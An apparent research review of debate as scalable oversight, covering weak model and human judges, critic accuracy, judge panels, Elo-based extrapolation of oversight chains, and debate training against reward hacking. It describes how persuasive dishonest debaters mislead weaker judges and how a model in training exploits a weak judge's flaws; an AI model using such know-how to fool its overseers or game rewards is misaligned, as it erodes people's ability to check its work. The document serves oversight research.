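A direct test would vary the gap in ability between two debaters, give each the correct answer equally often, and report the judge's accuracy separately for debates in which the stronger debater had it and debates in which the weaker one did. A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no such experiment. Recent work varies the judge instead. Carro and colleagues (2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters throughout their study, so only the judges differed in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the chances of successful oversight depend on Elo ratings, but in its version of debate the two opposing players are the debaters and the judge.

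The closest test is the debate condition in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, which paired models of different accuracy. The stronger model in each pair was right in 60 to 69 percent of the disputes, depending on the dataset. After the debate, the judge was more accurate than the stronger model in only 2 of 12 combinations of debaters, dataset and judge, and was below 50 percent in 7. A judge that tended to side with the stronger debater would have scored above 50 percent, because that debater was right more often. The judges' average accuracy was 49.2 percent, so there is no sign that they favoured either the stronger debater or the correct answer. Some of the scores may be low because the judge could choose an option that neither debater had defended.

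The models' replies to each other seem to have lowered the judge's accuracy. When the judge read two separate consultancies by the same models, it was right 57.0 percent of the time on average. But in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, judges were slightly more accurate with debates between copies than with two consultancies. The capability gap between the debaters may be one reason for the difference, but the judges were also much weaker and the questions much harder. The main results also don't separate disputes in which the stronger model was right from those in which it was wrong.

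Data for a better test may already exist. To calculate win rates, Arnesen and colleagues had every version of their model debate every other version, with each arguing both sides of every question. The fully trained version won 82.5 percent of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts, a gap of about 270 Elo points. Sorting the verdicts in these debates by which version had the correct answer would show how often the judge picks that answer when the weaker debater defends it.

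## Judges weaker than both debaters

A judge can also give way, dropping a correct view it held before the debate because the debater on the wrong side makes a persuasive case that the judge can't check. This is a harmful flip and may also be a capitulation. Two equally strong debaters reduce the risk because each can expose the other's errors. But the judge still has to tell which argument is sound, and it may be unable to evaluate either.

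To tell whether a debate changed a judge's mind, experimenters need to know what the judge would have decided without the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes this comparison for one-sided advocacy. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 119 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether each solution was correct. When it read only the solutions, it rejected 25 correct ones and accepted 19 wrong ones. Reading Opus 4.6's defence of each solution reduced the number of correct solutions it rejected to 3, but raised the number of wrong ones it accepted to 33 (calculated from the published error rates).

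### The picture in 2024

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with a judge that answered the question directly. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw the whole question.

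In their open debates, where one debater chooses its own answer, judges accepted a wrong choice less often than they did after open consultancies. This setting is closer to ordinary use because the model argues for a wrong answer only when it has made a mistake or has some reason to mislead.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary of these experiments, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when the judge and debaters were the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

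### Critics that judge better than the judge

The 2026 experiments with Opus 4.6 went further and let both debaters choose their positions. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy, the critic, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. Both then wrote two rounds of arguments, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiments used the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 976 competitive programming problems.

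The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the judge read only the solution, when it also read the proposer's defence (consultancy), and when it read a debate. The last column shows how often the critic was right to agree or disagree. All figures are calculated from the published error rates.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
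| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs, where the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge that read only the solution. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs, where the gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge and the critic in the last pair was barely more accurate.

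A simple formula shows why this comparison matters. Suppose the judge alone is right in a share a of cases and the critic in a share k. If the judge adopts the critic's verdict in a share t of cases, regardless of who is right, then

accuracy = (1 − t)·a + t·k,

and the gain from listening is t·(k − a). A judge that defers to a less accurate critic loses by it. A judge that checks the critic's claims can beat the formula, because it will follow the critic mainly when the critic is right.

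How well the debater and judge solve problems is a poorer guide to whether debate helps the judge. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but debate helped only Qwen3.5-122B's judge. A model can be better than a smaller model at writing programs without being better at spotting mistakes in them.

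*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds a second condition, that the judge has to check what the critic says. In one problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested number, but it accepted some requests that no tree could meet. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, read only the program, it traced the examples from the problem statement and judged the program correct. After the critic explained what the smallest possible sum was, the judge tried a small tree of its own and found that the program returned the wrong sum.

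The gpt-oss judge handled another correct objection badly. The program printed 4 for the input 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which it credited the program with a nonexistent special rule for 0, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts. It found that Qwen3.5-35B had done its own checking in 98 percent of the correct verdicts it gave after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82 percent after a consultancy but only 31 percent after a debate. No person has verified these labels. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two.

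Replacing the judge while keeping the same debates gives a cleaner test. The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting wrong ones. Each is

F1 = 2·hits / (2·hits + false alarms + misses).

If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never rejects a wrong one.

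With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 was 0.692 after a consultancy and 0.833 after a debate. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts, the figures were 0.805 and 0.837. The benefit of debate shrank from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge did better without a critic. Part of the 14-point benefit also came from the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the weaker judge did better after a consultancy, and the benefit of debate was 7 points.

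### When the critic is wrong

A judge that relies on a better critic may also adopt the critic's mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments, compares the judge's recall on questions the critic got right with its recall on questions the critic got wrong.

| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
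| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The post does not define recall, but the other published figures for gpt-oss suggest that it means the share of verdicts that were right, rather than the usual share of correct solutions that a judge accepts. The gpt-oss critic was right on 79.8 percent of the programming problems, so this reading gives an accuracy of 0.798 × 0.903 + 0.202 × 0.564, or 83.5 percent, close to the judge's actual 83.1. Under the usual meaning, the judge would have accepted about 89 percent of the correct solutions, but it accepted 95 percent. Neither reading fits the two Qwen pairs well, so some doubt remains.

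On this reading, gpt-oss-20B was right about 90 percent of the time when the critic was right and 56 percent of the time when the critic was wrong. The two figures come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the harm done by a bad critic. Elasky and colleagues point out that the questions the critic got wrong are probably harder, so the judge might have done badly on them anyway. Measuring the harm would require the judge's verdicts on those same questions without a critic.

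They nevertheless suspect that the judges mostly accept the critic's argument without checking it. According to the transcript reviews, Qwen3.5-35B checked almost all of its correct verdicts. But the same judge was right less than half the time when the critic was wrong, so the reviews may overstate its independence. A judge that works through a critic's argument step by step can look as if it is checking, even if it would have followed a bad argument in the same way.

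The critics in these experiments also had no reason to mislead anyone, because they could agree with a correct solution. A commenter on the post objected that this makes the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than the adversarial debate that scalable oversight needs to test. The objection is fair, because following an honest critic may help a judge a good deal, but following a critic that benefits from misleading the judge would be dangerous.

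### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested an adversarial version with both people and models as judges. They used their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about supersonic aircraft and other technologies, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge chose between the two statements before and after the debate, so the researchers could see directly which judges changed their minds. They selected the human judges so that about half initially believed the false general claim about the technology.

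Five experiments with people produced 507 judgments. In the experiment that gave the main result, each person read a single debate and judged alone. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before and 53 after. People who questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but it is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below the 50 percent that guessing would give and ended only a little above it. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance in groups of this size. People's confidence after the debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments with debates and group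 discussions, judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of judgments were that confident.

The results for model judges varied considerably. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if debate made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below .05.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
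|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy may be due to chance, but Gemma-3-4B's almost certainly is not. Gemma, a small open model, answered correctly nearly three quarters of the time before the debate and did no better than a coin toss after reading both sides. The honest debater was as able as its opponent, so a difference in ability cannot explain the drop. The judge apparently could not tell which case was stronger and abandoned many of its correct answers.

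In another version, a prompt gave each model judge a true or a false general belief about the technology. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges rose slightly, from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, if they had been given a true belief, and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent if they had been given a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent for judges with a true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 percent for those with a false one.

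Half of the consultants argued for the wrong statement, so if judges yielded to whoever was speaking, their accuracy would move towards 50 percent from above or below, as it did here. Debate seems to have prevented this by giving each judge a debater who shared its view. This kept correct judges from being persuaded of the wrong statement, but it also gave mistaken judges better arguments for it.

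This did not happen with every model. Among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after a debate. The prompts may partly explain the variation, because they instructed judges to answer from their assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that changed little may have been following the first instruction.

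### Panels of judges

Several judges might correct one another when one gives way. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three and seven model judges, each given a true or false belief in its prompt. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, the judges discussed the case and decided again. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a different demographic persona for each judge.

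The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion, in percent.

| Panel | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| 3 judges, mixed | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| 7 judges, mixed | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite happened in mixed panels, although with three judges this reversal could be due to chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In panels of seven copies, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, but this could be due to chance.

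The pattern among copies resembles the conformity of debaters in open-answer debate. In panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers about three times as often as majority judges, and about ten times as often when the panel had to reach a consensus. Conformity alone doesn't explain why correct minorities changed their answers more often than mistaken ones, because it would affect both equally. Wrong arguments may have been more persuasive, or the judges may have held false beliefs more firmly than true ones because only the false beliefs depended on obeying the prompt.

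It is also unclear what made the mixed panels better. They differed from the others in both models and personas, and some of their models may reason better than Claude Sonnet 4. Panels of three and seven judges had about the same final accuracy.

Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after they read the debate and was 62.2 percent after they talked it over. A vote weighted by each person's confidence, without discussion, raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Collecting separate verdicts from several judges may therefore work better than having them look for agreement.

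### A wider gap between the debaters and the judge

Engels and colleagues tried to calculate how oversight weakens as this gap grows. They had many models play four oversight games, including debate, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as the overseer and as the system being overseen. They compared these ratings with the models' general Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers.

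For debate, the calculation treats the judge as the overseer and gives both debaters the same rating, so it assumes they are equally strong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. The debaters' equal strength probably explains why they did not win more often, since a more capable model improves both the honest and the dishonest side's speeches. The result would not apply to a debate in which only the dishonest side became stronger.

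The researchers used the fitted ratings to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still, and so on up to the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For instance, if two steps each succeed 72 percent of the time, both succeed only about 52 percent of the time.

When the most capable system was 400 points above the first overseer, the chance of success with the best number of steps was 51.7 percent in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three games. The baselines differ, because a judge that picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate figure falls towards 50 percent as the gap widens, so at 400 points debate has already lost nearly all of its advantage over random guessing.

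This is an extrapolation that assumes the straight lines fitted to existing models continue for stronger ones. The debates also used short question sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, more capable models were hardly better judges.

### Training under a weak judge

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, its mistakes do more damage, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts. This is one form of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are given. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests whether debate prevents it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human rater.)

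The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three formats:

- one turn, in which the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the answer is correct
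- two turns, in which a second copy of the model argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides
- three turns, in which the first copy also replies to the criticism

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training never used the correct answers, which served only to measure progress.

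With one turn, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, even though the rewards kept rising. With two turns, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between one-turn training and training on correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the small gain of two points, because on questions without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

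The model exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but the solver's reply in the third turn largely made up for this. Training can also teach debaters to persuade a judge with bad arguments, so the experimenters had to restrict what the debaters could do.

The value of the reply seems to conflict with the results of the programming and puzzle experiments, where judges did just as well without rebuttals. The critics' incentives may explain the difference. In those experiments, a critic could agree with a correct solution, which left nothing to rebut. In the training experiment, the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if it was correct. A weak judge may then need the solver to show why an objection fails. Training itself could also explain the difference, since a reply might improve what a model learns without changing many individual verdicts.

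### The judge's weakness and the task

A weaker judge has more to gain from a debate but may be less able to use it. The two Qwen judges of the same debates show the first effect, because the stronger one gained much less. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B show the second effect. These results give some support to the idea that debate helps most when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. However, Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and human judges improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters.

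The kind of weakness a judge has also matters. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 50 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it judged 91.7 percent of the solutions correctly after a debate. A judge that cannot find the rule behind a puzzle may still test a proposed rule against the examples. On a task where checking is as hard as solving, the same gap in ability would probably reduce the judge's accuracy much more.

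Other differences come from the task. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, language-model judges did well partly because the debaters quoted a story that the judges had not read. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own model judges gained so little because they had probably met the relevant facts in training, so debate could only confirm what they knew or talk them out of it.

Some tasks also make false objections easier to believe. Critics objected to a correct solution in 0.8 to 1.7 percent of all ARC-AGI-2 cases, but in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of the programming cases. False claims about what a program does are harder to catch than false claims about a grid, because the judge can check a grid against the examples but cannot run the program.

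The choice of baseline also affects whether debate appears to help. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems, on which the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 when it read only the solution. Debate had not helped this pair with programming, and in mathematics it beat consultancy only by avoiding the harm that consultancy did.

The answer key can also be wrong. In programming experiments that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, judges accepted 90 percent of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, but only 30 percent when they read the program alone. The researchers then reviewed all 1,140 problems in the set and found faults in 646, including tests that no valid program could pass. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the rise to these faults, so some of the judges' apparent errors were correct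 verdicts.

Because so much depends on the models and the task, the paper recommends a trial before anyone relies on debate. Developers would use a small sample of questions with known answers to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. No such sample exists for the questions that most need oversight, so developers would have to use easier questions and assume that the critic keeps its advantage on the harder ones.
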